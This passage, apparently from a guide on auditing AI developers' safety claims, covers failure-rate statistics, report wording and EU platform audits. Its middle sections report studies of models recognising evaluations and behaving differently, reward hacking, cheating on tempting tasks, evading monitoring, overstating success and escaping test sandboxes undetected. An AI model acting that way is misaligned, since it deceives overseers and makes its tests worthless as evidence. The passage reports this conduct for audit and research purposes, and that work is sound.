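Without such a control, the auditor has to count failures. If the assistant fails in a proportion *p* of sessions and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would exceed 95%.

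Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table shows what each bound would mean for an assistant with a million sessions a day.

| Test sessions with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
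| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Ten thousand sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate 30 times the one in claim (d). To support the claim, the auditor needs about 300,000 such sessions. If each session cost a dollar to run and grade, testing this one claim would cost as much as the lowest estimate Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire audit at AAL-1.

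A test of 300,000 sessions is enough only if none of them fails. A test that allows for one failure needs about 474,000 sessions to support the same claim. To have a good chance of passing, the assistant also needs a failure rate far below the one the developer claims. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, claim (d) is true, but the chance of 300,000 sessions without a failure is only 22%. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74%.

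The auditor could accept less confidence, perhaps in a limited assurance engagement. At 80% confidence, about 161,000 clean sessions would be enough. That is still far more than an auditor could review by hand, so an automated grader would have to grade most of them. If the grader misses one failure in five, the auditor needs 375,000 sessions to get the bound that 300,000 would give with a perfect grader.

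### When the trials are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that sessions are independent, but testers rarely write 10,000 unrelated tasks. They might write 100 templates and have a program produce 100 versions of each, with different file names and wording. If the assistant handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too.

A standard approximation for grouped samples divides the number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. The correlation is 0 if the versions are independent and 1 if all versions of a template always have the same result.

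| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent sessions | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 920 | 1 in 310 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 34 |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the bound about 11 times as high. The auditor cannot estimate the correlation from a perfect result, because there are no failures to compare. The auditor could instead estimate it from an older version of the assistant that did fail, or write more templates with fewer variants of each.

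Failures in use can also depend on each other. Someone who finds a request that makes the assistant delete files may post it online, and thousands of people may try it the next day. Tests of ordinary sessions cannot give a reliable rate for failures that spread this way.

### When the trials are not typical of use

The bound applies only to the kinds of sessions in the test. Suppose 2% of customers' sessions run for several hours, but every test session lasted ten minutes. If the assistant fails in 1 in 1,000 of the long sessions, those failures alone amount to 1 in every 50,000 sessions overall. Claim (d) is then false, no matter how many more short sessions the auditor tests.

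One way to make tests more typical is to start from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that OpenAI's users had held with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. An automated grader checked the new replies for 20 types of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations to check the forecasts they had made from these tests. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

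The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

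The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task properly. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the developer had claimed a rate below 10 per 100,000, an auditor relying on the simulation would have supported a false claim.

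Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The method is weakest when the model uses tools that depend on the state of something outside the conversation, as in claim (d). The main study also excluded business accounts, file attachments and OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI describes the method as representative only of risks above a certain frequency in current use.

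Outside auditors may be able to use a weaker version. Williams and colleagues also tried public conversations from the WildChat collection, and the forecasts were less accurate but still informative.

After release, an auditor can examine real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about another 2%. That sample is large enough to refute a claim that such behaviour is rare, but it would be far too small to confirm claim (d), because 8,600 sessions without a deletion would give an upper bound on the deletion rate of only about 1 in 2,900.

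### Models that suspect a test

Even a realistic set of tasks may give misleading results if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

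In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. The 96% figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would.

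Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanies the model, has a figure closer to what an auditor needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

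An auditor would want to know whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, and by how much. As Cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of either. The 43% figure might not matter if awareness only changed the order in which the model opened some files, but if awareness stopped the model from deleting those files, the test results would be nearly useless as evidence for claim (d).

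Two recent experiments tried to measure the effect by telling models that they were in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single task, which peralice chose because it had produced the most telling change before. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

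Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, reached a rather different result at OpenAI. They tested agents on long tasks that involved a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared the agents' decisions with similar ones in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other.

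The two experiments may be compatible, because peralice's extra line also gave the model a hint about the purpose of the test. But they mean that an auditor can't allow for models that behave better under observation by subtracting a few points from every result, because some models seem to behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison also depends on how well they matched the test decisions with the real ones, which is a matter of judgement.

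Auditors should not excuse a model's bad behaviour on the grounds that its reasoning treated the situation as unreal. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

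Reading a model's reasoning may become a less reliable way to tell whether it suspects it is being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous limit among models AISI had tested was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Anthropic had already described test awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and not always put into words, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

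### What a test score measures

A test can also mislead when the model does not detect that it is being tested. The test may not measure what it is supposed to measure (a lack of construct validity), or its results may not carry over to real conditions (a lack of ecological validity). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect both kinds of validity and to state the assumptions on which each finding depends.

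In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for problems that could invalidate a result, such as reward hacking and refusals that obscure the behaviour under test.

AISI's results show how much the way refusals are counted can change a measured escape rate. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a model, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs. If those refusals count as safe outcomes, its rate of undetected escapes falls to about 16%.

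Both figures are correct, but the 45% describes how well the model can escape when it tries, while the 16% describes how often it escaped when someone asked it to. A developer's claim that "the assistant evades monitoring in fewer than 20% of attempts" could therefore be right or wrong depending on what counts as an attempt, so the criteria must define the term before the test. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure is an estimate for the product that customers use.

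Improvement on a benchmark can be misleading. On peralice's benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that the two models lied and exploited weak scoring about equally often. If that is right, Fable 5.2 had mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps. An auditor should therefore include some tasks that don't look like tests of honesty.

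### Inherent limitation or missing evidence?

Some of these problems look like inherent limitations, which an auditor can describe without modifying the conclusion. A developer would much prefer that, because it could publish a clean report with a sentence such as "like all AI systems, the assistant may behave differently in use". For claim (d), that sentence would hide the main problem, because the claim is about use and the auditor would be admitting that the tests may not be evidence about use.

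A good way to tell an inherent limitation from missing evidence is to ask whether the statement would be false if the doubt proved justified. If an update in January made the assistant careless with files, a claim about the November version would still be true, so the possibility of later changes is an inherent limitation. But claim (d) would be false if the November version was careful only when it recognised a test. That doubt concerns missing evidence, so the auditor must consider modifying the conclusion.

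The opposing view is that every assurance report leaves some risk that the statement is false. A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, and dishonest managers can fool a competent auditor. Auditors also give clean opinions on company accounts that contain estimates of pension costs decades ahead. If auditors issued a disclaimer whenever they suspected that a model recognises tests, they would do so in almost every report on an AI system's behaviour. Customers could then no longer use the reports to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

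This serious objection shows that the question about a false statement isn't enough on its own. The auditor also has to judge how likely the problem is and how large it could be. Even reasonable assurance allows for some risk, but ISA 200, the standard on the overall objectives of a financial audit, says that the inherent limits of an audit don't justify settling for less than persuasive evidence.

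The auditor should try to measure how much test awareness affects the results before deciding how to classify the problem. Suppose the assistant refuses 99.4% of prohibited requests in the tests, and the developer claims at least 98%. The auditor could compare how often it refuses obvious test requests with how often it refuses similar requests in copies of real conversations. If the difference is at most half a percentage point, the refusal rate is still above 98%, and the auditor can describe the remaining doubt as a limitation. If the difference could be 27 points, as in peralice's experiment, or if nobody can estimate it, the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion.

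Accounts present a pension cost as an estimate that depends on stated assumptions, so readers know that the true cost may differ. Developers could improve their claims in the same way, by publishing an estimated failure rate with its range, the method and the assumption that the system behaves the same in use as in the tests. The auditor could then conclude on whether the developer made the estimate properly. But if the evidence contradicts the assumption, disclosing it doesn't make the estimate sound.

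### Which conclusion fits

**If the gap affects one risk area**, the auditor should normally qualify the conclusion. If the auditor has verified the refusal rates, the list of failure modes and the training data, but could run only 10,000 sessions for claim (d), the statement holds except for the possible effect of that gap. A disclaimer would be right if customers were buying the assistant mainly to manage their files, because claim (d) would then be fundamental to their understanding of the statement.

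If the gap affects every area, the auditor should disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. This would apply if the assistant recognised nearly all the tests and nobody could estimate how that changed its behaviour, because the refusal rates would then be as doubtful as the results on file deletions. At least one outside evaluator of frontier models has declined to draw a conclusion for a similar reason.

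The developer can narrow the claim to what the tests can show. The auditor can then give a clean conclusion on a claim such as "version 4.1 deleted no files without permission in 300,000 simulated sessions in October 2026". The narrower claim must still be useful to customers, and the developer's statement must not present it as a failure rate in use. The developer should make the change before the auditor signs the engagement letter, because a poor test result isn't a good reason to change the terms later.

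## Paragraphs that inform readers without changing the conclusion

Auditors often need to tell readers something that doesn't affect whether the developer's statement is right. Customers may want to know that a court case threatens the assistant, or that a different firm examined an earlier version. Under ISAE 3000, auditors can include this information through Emphasis of Matter paragraphs, Other Matter paragraphs, descriptions of inherent limitations, and wording about who should use the report and for what purpose.

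Under paragraph 68, the auditor must keep such text clearly separate from the conclusion and word it so that readers can tell it isn't meant to detract from the conclusion. An Emphasis of Matter or Other Matter paragraph also needs its own heading and a clear indication that the conclusion is not modified. If the matter should have changed the conclusion, this indication doesn't make the paragraph acceptable and is itself another error in the report.

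### Emphasis of Matter

An Emphasis of Matter paragraph draws attention to something that the auditor considers fundamental to users' understanding. Under paragraph 73(a), the developer's statement must already disclose the matter. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 706 (Revised)* (ISA 706), which governs these paragraphs in audits of company accounts, gives examples such as a major catastrophe or an exceptional lawsuit with an uncertain outcome. The auditor must also tell readers where to find the full disclosure.

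Suppose publishers have sued the developer over its training data. The auditor might write:

> *Emphasis of matter: court case over training data*
>
> We draw attention to note 6 of the developer's statement. It describes a court case over the assistant's training data and explains that the developer may have to withdraw version 4.1 if it loses. We have not modified our conclusion in respect of this matter.

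If note 6 described the case but not the possible withdrawal, the auditor couldn't add that fact here. They would have to ask the developer to complete the note and, if it refused, consider whether the omission was a material misstatement.

For the same reason, an auditor can't use this device to reveal that the assistant deletes customers' backups when the developer has left that failure off its list. The statement contains nothing to emphasise, and the omission calls for a modified conclusion. If the developer adds the failure before the auditor signs, an Emphasis of Matter paragraph becomes possible and could be very useful, because customers can easily overlook entry 41 in a list of 42. (Under paragraph 77, the auditor can also use one to point to a misstatement that the developer has itself disclosed.)

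Auditors sometimes use the "Emphasis of Matter" heading more loosely. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish a yearly independent audit, and several of these reports follow ISAE 3000. In its 2025 report on the social network X, the accounting firm BDO used the heading to explain that it had not tested compliance with most codes of conduct because they did not apply to X in that period. This describes the scope of the audit, so it belongs under "Other Matter" or in the description of the scope. In EY's report on the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), the section "Emphasis of certain matters" consists largely of general reminders, such as that internal controls may not prevent every error.

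Each of these reminders is harmless on its own, but ISA 706 warns that using such paragraphs widely may make them less effective. A customer who has read the same reminders in five reports may skip that section in the sixth, even though it mentions the court case.

### Other Matter

An Other Matter paragraph covers something that is not in the statement but helps users understand the engagement, the auditor's responsibilities or the report. In one sample report in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the auditor uses it to explain that only part of the previous year's information went through an assurance engagement. An AI developer that compares its new model with an old one creates a similar need:

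> *Other matter: results for the previous version*
>
> The developer's statement compares version 4.1 with version 3.2. Another firm examined the refusal rates for version 3.2 and gave a qualified conclusion in May 2026 because of a shortfall in Thai. We have not examined version 3.2, and our conclusion covers only version 4.1. We have not modified our conclusion in respect of this matter.

Without this paragraph, customers might assume the auditor checked both columns of the comparison. If the earlier report is confidential, the auditor may need permission to mention it, because an Other Matter paragraph doesn't override professional secrecy.

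When management blocks so much evidence that an auditor would normally withdraw, but the law doesn't allow withdrawal, ISA 706 lets the auditor use an Other Matter paragraph to explain why they stayed. The report would still need a disclaimer. This provision could matter if a law made AI audits compulsory.

The usual misuse of an Other Matter paragraph is to put anything awkward in it. ISA 706 excludes information that management has to provide, so the auditor can't simply move the deleted backups there from an Emphasis of Matter paragraph. The statement "we did not receive the incident log for March to June" doesn't belong there either, because it describes missing evidence, which may call for a modified conclusion.

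### Inherent limitations

Paragraph 69(e) requires the auditor to describe, where appropriate, any significant limits on what measurement against the criteria can show. Explanatory paragraph A165 allows the auditor to leave out limits that users can be expected to understand well. A165 suggests mentioning, for example, that a past evaluation of a company's controls may not apply to later periods, because conditions change or people stop following the procedures.

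An inherent limitation exists whether or not the developer has disclosed it, so the auditor can describe it without waiting for the developer to do so. For the refusal rates, the wording might be:

> *Inherent limitations*
>
> The assistant can answer the same request differently each time. One thousand requests per language cannot cover every way of wording a prohibited request. The refusal rates describe version 4.1 between 12 and 30 October 2026 and do not show how later versions will behave or how version 4.1 will respond to attack methods discovered after those dates.

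This is more helpful than "AI systems have inherent limitations" because it identifies the figures that readers should treat with caution. The IAASB's sample reports are similarly specific. For example, one connects the uncertainty to a company's supply-chain emissions figures and refers readers to the section where the company explains its estimates.

Standard wording is common. EY's report on Google Play, BDO's report on X, and Deloitte's *Independent Practitioner's Assurance Report* on the online clothing retailer Zalando all include nearly the same sentence about how quickly digital services change. The sentence is true, but it doesn't indicate which parts of Google Play, X or Zalando are likely to change first.

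The problem is more serious when the limitation covers the subject of the conclusion. Under "Inherent limitations", EY wrote that it had examined only certain aspects of Google Play's algorithmic systems and gave no assurance of any kind on their design, operation and monitoring. This can be reasonable, because an auditor can check whether a platform has explained how its recommendations work without vouching for the algorithm itself. But some conclusions about legal compliance depend on what an algorithm does, and an auditor can't support those while giving no assurance on the algorithm. Deloitte's version for Zalando is better because it makes an exception for the aspects relevant to the legal requirements.

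The same exclusion would remove most of the content from a report on an AI assistant. If the auditor gave no assurance on how the model operates, customers could not know how to interpret a clean conclusion that it refuses 98% of prohibited requests.

### Purpose and permitted users

When the criteria are designed for a specific purpose, paragraph 69(f) requires the auditor to alert readers to this and warn them that the statement may not suit another purpose. Explanatory paragraph A166 gives the example of criteria that a regulator has designed for its own use. Under A167, the auditor may also restrict the report to specific users.

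> *Purpose and use of this report*
>
> The developer measured refusals against criteria the regulator wrote for assistants used by adults at work. The statement may not be suitable for another purpose, such as deciding whether the assistant is safe for children. We prepared this report solely for the developer and the regulator.

A school that came across the report would learn from the second sentence why it shouldn't rely on the result, but would learn from the third only that the auditor didn't write the report for it.

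Restricting who may use a report is odd when the law requires it to be published. BDO limited use of its report on X to the company, the European Commission and the national regulator, although X had to publish it. EY's restriction for Google Play expressly excludes users of the service. Users of these platforms can therefore read reports that the auditors say are not for their use.

ISAE 3000 defines intended users as those the auditor expects to use the report, and an auditor can hardly expect only the named users to use a published one. The choice of users also affects what is material. Misquoted payment terms might seem immaterial if the only users are the developer and a regulator concerned with weapons, but they would matter much more if business customers were also users. The auditor should therefore decide who the users are before setting materiality, and should not restrict the report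 to fewer users at the end to make an inconvenient error immaterial.

### How to recognise a disguised qualification

A simple test is to reread the developer's statement and the conclusion without the paragraph. If the conclusion is still right, the paragraph only informs readers. If readers would now trust a claim that the auditor knows is wrong or can't support, the paragraph is a disguised qualification.

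| Sentence in the report | Is a clean conclusion right without it? | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Note 6 describes a court case over the training data. | Yes | Use an Emphasis of Matter paragraph |
| Another firm examined version 3.2. | Yes | Use an Other Matter paragraph |
| Later versions may behave differently. | Yes | Describe an inherent limitation |
| In Portuguese, the assistant refused 961 of 1,000 requests, not 985. | No | Qualify the conclusion |
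| The developer withheld two of its 15 training datasets. | Not unless other evidence fills the gap | Consider a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer |
| We assumed that the incident log was complete. | Unclear | Test the assumption before signing |

ISA 706 also explicitly lets an auditor of accounts emphasise a matter only if it doesn't require a modified opinion. ISAE 3000 doesn't state this rule, but the auditor reaches the same result through paragraph 74. The criterion is least decisive for weak test results, where the auditor also has to judge how likely and how large the problem is.

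Deloitte's report on Zalando is a good case to try it on. Under "Emphasis of Matter", Deloitte wrote that it could not rely on the operation of the company's controls and had tested the underlying transactions and data instead. This passes the test, provided that the substitute evidence was good enough. (It would fit better under Other Matter, since it explains how the auditor worked.)

The next paragraph is harder to defend because it leaves readers to guess whether the evidence was good enough. Deloitte reported that in some cases it had found no other data against which to check completeness with reasonable assurance, but it did not identify the data or the legal obligations affected. Yet its overall opinion made exceptions only for four cases of partial non-compliance, and it described its evidence as sufficient. If the gaps were immaterial or contributed to those four cases, Deloitte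 could have said so in one more sentence.

### Why these reports date quickly

A report on company accounts covers a particular year, but customers who read a report on an AI assistant mostly want to know about the assistant they are using today. Since the tests, the developer may have retrained the model, rewritten the standing instructions, adjusted a filter or connected a new tool. Even if the developer changes nothing, users may discover a new way to get round the assistant's refusals.

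The delay before signing makes this worse. EY signed its report on Google Play 88 days after the audit period ended, and Deloitte signed its report on Zalando after 106 days. In July 2025, after the audit period but before Deloitte signed, Zalando replaced its spreadsheet-based system for handling reports of illegal content. Deloitte disclosed the change, but its findings described a system that was no longer in use. If an AI developer releases a new version every three weeks and the auditor needs five weeks to write up the tests, every report will describe a version that has already been replaced.

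ISAE 3000 allows the auditor to specify the date or period that the statement covers, but has no system of expiry dates. The auditor and the developer could agree on a clause like this one:

> *What our conclusion covers and when it lapses*
>
> Our conclusion covers version 4.1 of the assistant with the standing instructions of 12 October 2026, the refusal filter switched on, and the file and web tools listed in annex B. We tested it through an ordinary customer account. The conclusion stops applying to the assistant on sale on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains or replaces the model or changes the standing instructions, the refusal filter or the tools. It also stops applying earlier if the developer or we learn of a method that reduces refusals of the test requests below 98% in any language. After it lapses, the conclusion remains our view of version 4.1 when we tested it.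 The developer has agreed to tell us of any of these events within three working days and to mark the report as lapsed wherever it publishes or advertises it.

The claims go out of date in different ways. A new filter could immediately change the refusal rates in claim (a), but it would not put test questions into the training data, so claim (c) could remain true until the next round of training. Claim (b), about known failure modes, describes the developer's records on one date and stays true of that date even as the list becomes less complete. An auditor who gives separate conclusions could therefore attach different conditions to each.

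Any condition under which the conclusion lapses should concern something that may happen after the auditor signs. "This conclusion lapses if the developer withheld training data from us" would not be acceptable, because the developer had either withheld data or not by the time the auditor signed. If the auditor doesn't know whether the developer withheld data, the auditor is missing evidence.

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose "live certification". Each certification would specify the model version, the safety configuration, how the company offers the system, and which changes require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certification would automatically be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software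 to monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

Automatic monitoring differs from the clause above mainly in who notices the change. The auditor need not keep testing after signing, so the clause depends on the developer to report changes honestly, with the fixed end date as a backstop. Monitoring would catch changes that a developer failed to mention, but it would cost more and require the auditor to have lasting access to the system.

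Both approaches leave open which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this and that an AI system's behaviour may shift subtly or gradually. They also warn auditors against overreacting. If the conclusion stopped applying whenever a developer corrected a spelling mistake in the standing instructions, developers would either stop making small improvements or stop buying reports. The clause could exempt harmless edits, but the developer shouldn't be the only one deciding which edits are harmless.

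### When the developer advertises the audit

A developer that has paid for a report will usually want to mention it. When Meta (2024) published its DSA audit, it announced that over 90% of the conclusions showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". Meta released the audit report at the same time, so readers could compare the two. They would have learned much less from the percentage alone.

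Under explanatory paragraph A158, an auditor doesn't report through a seal or similar symbol unless a written report is readily available wherever the symbol appears, for instance through a link. A seal on the assistant's sales page should therefore take customers to the report, including any "except for" qualification.

If an auditor has restricted a report to the developer and a regulator, customers who click on a public seal can't read the report. The auditor should either lift the restriction or refuse to provide a seal.

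A158 binds only the auditor, so a developer can still write "independently audited" in its own advertisements. Paragraph 62 requires the auditor to read other information in a document that contains both the statement and the report, and to follow up material inconsistencies, but most advertisements are separate documents. The engagement letter could fill this gap by requiring any mention of the audit to state the version, the date and the type of conclusion, to link to the report, and to be removed when the conclusion lapses. BDO's terms for X instead prohibit anyone from reproducing or referring to the report without BDO's written permission, except to the extent X must do so to meet its duty to publish.

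Auditors also restrict reports to protect themselves from lawsuits. BDO states that, to the fullest extent the law permits, it accepts no responsibility to anyone but X unless it agrees otherwise in writing. The words "to the fullest extent" limit the clause, because the auditor can't decide what the law permits. According to A167, whether the auditor owes a legal responsibility depends on the circumstances of the case and the jurisdiction. Leaving out a restriction doesn't by itself make the auditor responsible to a particular reader.

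A clause restricting who may use the report does not necessarily remove any legal duty the auditor has to other readers. Suppose the report names only the developer as a user, but the auditor knew that a hospital would rely on it, answered the hospital's questions and let the developer put a seal on its sales page. A court might give that conduct more weight than the clause, though the result could differ between countries.

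### Redacted versions

A developer may be willing to publish most of a report but not all. Google published a "non-confidential version" of EY's report on Google Play. Brundage and colleagues propose several versions of an AI audit report: the full report for the board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators; a lightly redacted one for other staff and government bodies; and a public summary. The auditor would attest that the summary was fair, and disputes over redactions could go to arbitration.

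The attestation matters because a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. "The auditor confirmed that the assistant met the threshold in 11 languages" is true of the assistant that fails in Vietnamese, but a reader might not realise that the statement covered 12. The public version should at least keep the full conclusion, the reasons for any modification, the level of assurance, the criteria and the version tested. The developer could remove the exact wording of requests that got past the refusals, customers' names and details of its security systems, but readers should be able to see where it has done so.

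### Should everyone be able to read the report?

There are two good arguments for restricting a report. The first is that members of the public may misread it. They may take a clean conclusion on refusals as proof that the assistant gives sound medical advice, or not realize how little work limited assurance can involve. The second is that publication can help attackers. If a qualified conclusion mentions a refusal rate of 71% in Vietnamese, anyone with a translation program can use it to choose which language to try first.

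The argument against restricting who can read the report is that the people an AI system affects are often not the ones who bought it. A job applicant rejected by an AI system, or a patient whose hospital uses one to summarise records, has no contract with the developer and won't be on a list of permitted users. If only the developer and a regulator can read the report, these people can't find out whether it covered the system that affected them. Outside researchers can't check the auditor's methods either, and a developer can quote the favourable parts of a disappointing report without the public seeing the rest.

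If readers might misread the report, the auditor should mainly respond by writing more clearly and including the alert about purpose. Secrecy wouldn't prevent misunderstandings if the developer advertised the audit anyway. Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it usually justifies withholding details or delaying publication for a few weeks while the developer repairs the fault. It rarely justifies permanently hiding that the conclusion was qualified or which claim was wrong. An auditor who expects the public to see a seal should insist that the public can also read the conclusion and the reasons for it.

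## What auditors concluded about large online platforms in the EU

The largest public collection of modified conclusions that covers algorithmic systems comes from the yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to pay for an independent audit. The auditor checks compliance with Chapter III of the act, which covers subjects from users' complaints to recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), and with any codes of conduct the platform has signed. The platforms published 42 reports in the first two rounds, in late 2024 and late 2025, and began publishing a third round in late 2026.

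A DSA auditor concludes on whether the platform complied with the law, so a platform can't get a good result just by describing its failures accurately. That is sometimes possible when the auditor's conclusion is about an AI developer's statement.

### Three labels

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor must work to reasonable assurance and give one of three conclusions on each obligation:

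- "positive" if the platform complied;
- "positive with comments" if the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't substantively affect the conclusion;
- "negative" if the platform did not comply.

The benchmarks are the platform's own measures of compliance, such as a 72-hour limit where the law says "without undue delay".

The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion. This is positive only if every conclusion is positive, negative if any conclusion is negative, and "positive with comments" if at least one has comments and none is negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why, but there is no separate label for this.

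| DSA result | Nearest result under ISAE 3000 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Clean conclusion | Little |
| Positive with comments | Clean conclusion with recommendations | It sounds like a qualified conclusion, but the platform complied |
| Negative on one obligation | Qualified or adverse conclusion | There is no test of pervasiveness |
| Negative overall | Often a qualified conclusion | One failure is enough, however many obligations the platform met |
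| No conclusion, with an explanation | Disclaimer, or a qualified conclusion if the gap is confined | The regulation doesn't specify how the gap affects the overall opinion |

Auditors can give a "negative" conclusion for both small and total failures. A platform that answered most complaints on time and one that answered none could both receive "negative" for the same obligation. If the failure lasted for only part of the year, the auditor must document this, but the conclusion is still "negative". In its statement for YouTube's first audit, Google (2024) used the category "Partial compliance (negative – except for)", in which "except for" is the wording of a qualified conclusion.

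The scales also differ when the benchmark is poor. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor cannot give a clean conclusion if the criteria are unsuitable. But according to the introductory notes to the EU regulation, an auditor should choose "positive with comments" when a platform met its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks on that benchmark. A platform could read this as permission to set an easy benchmark.

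Holznagel (2025) argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself, not with a platform's interpretation of it. EY audited Facebook against the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where Meta had any. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's lowest threshold was seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

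The rule for overall opinions doesn't cover some cases in which an auditor can't reach a conclusion. Suppose an auditor gives 64 positive conclusions without comments and can't reach a sixty-fifth. The overall opinion can't be "positive", because not every conclusion is positive. It can't be "positive with comments" or "negative" either, because none of the conclusions has comments or is negative. Auditors have handled such cases in different ways.

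### The first two rounds

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

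These figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms it counts, including TikTok, so it is partly assessing its own work. It gives the first-round overall opinions only as percentages, so the counts in the table are the whole numbers that match those percentages. For three platforms in the second round, KPMG inferred the overall opinion because their audit reports didn't state one.

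Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's, or 18 of 19, included negative conclusions. This figure counts reports with a negative conclusion on at least one obligation. Only 16 of them had a negative overall opinion, because the auditor gave no overall opinion in the other two. Under the regulation, one negative conclusion would have been enough to make the overall opinion negative in those two as well. Wikipedia's opinion was not fully positive either, since KPMG (2025) found that all the first-round reports contained comments, negative conclusions or disclaimers.

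In the second round, 83% of the overall opinions were negative but only 6% of the conclusions on single obligations were, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor gives 65 conclusions and each has an independent 6% chance of being negative, the chance of at least one negative is 98%. Even at 1% per obligation, it would be 48%. This calculation is rough because real failures tend to cluster in particular platforms, but it shows why the overall opinion barely distinguishes a good platform from a bad one and why readers need the conclusions on single obligations.

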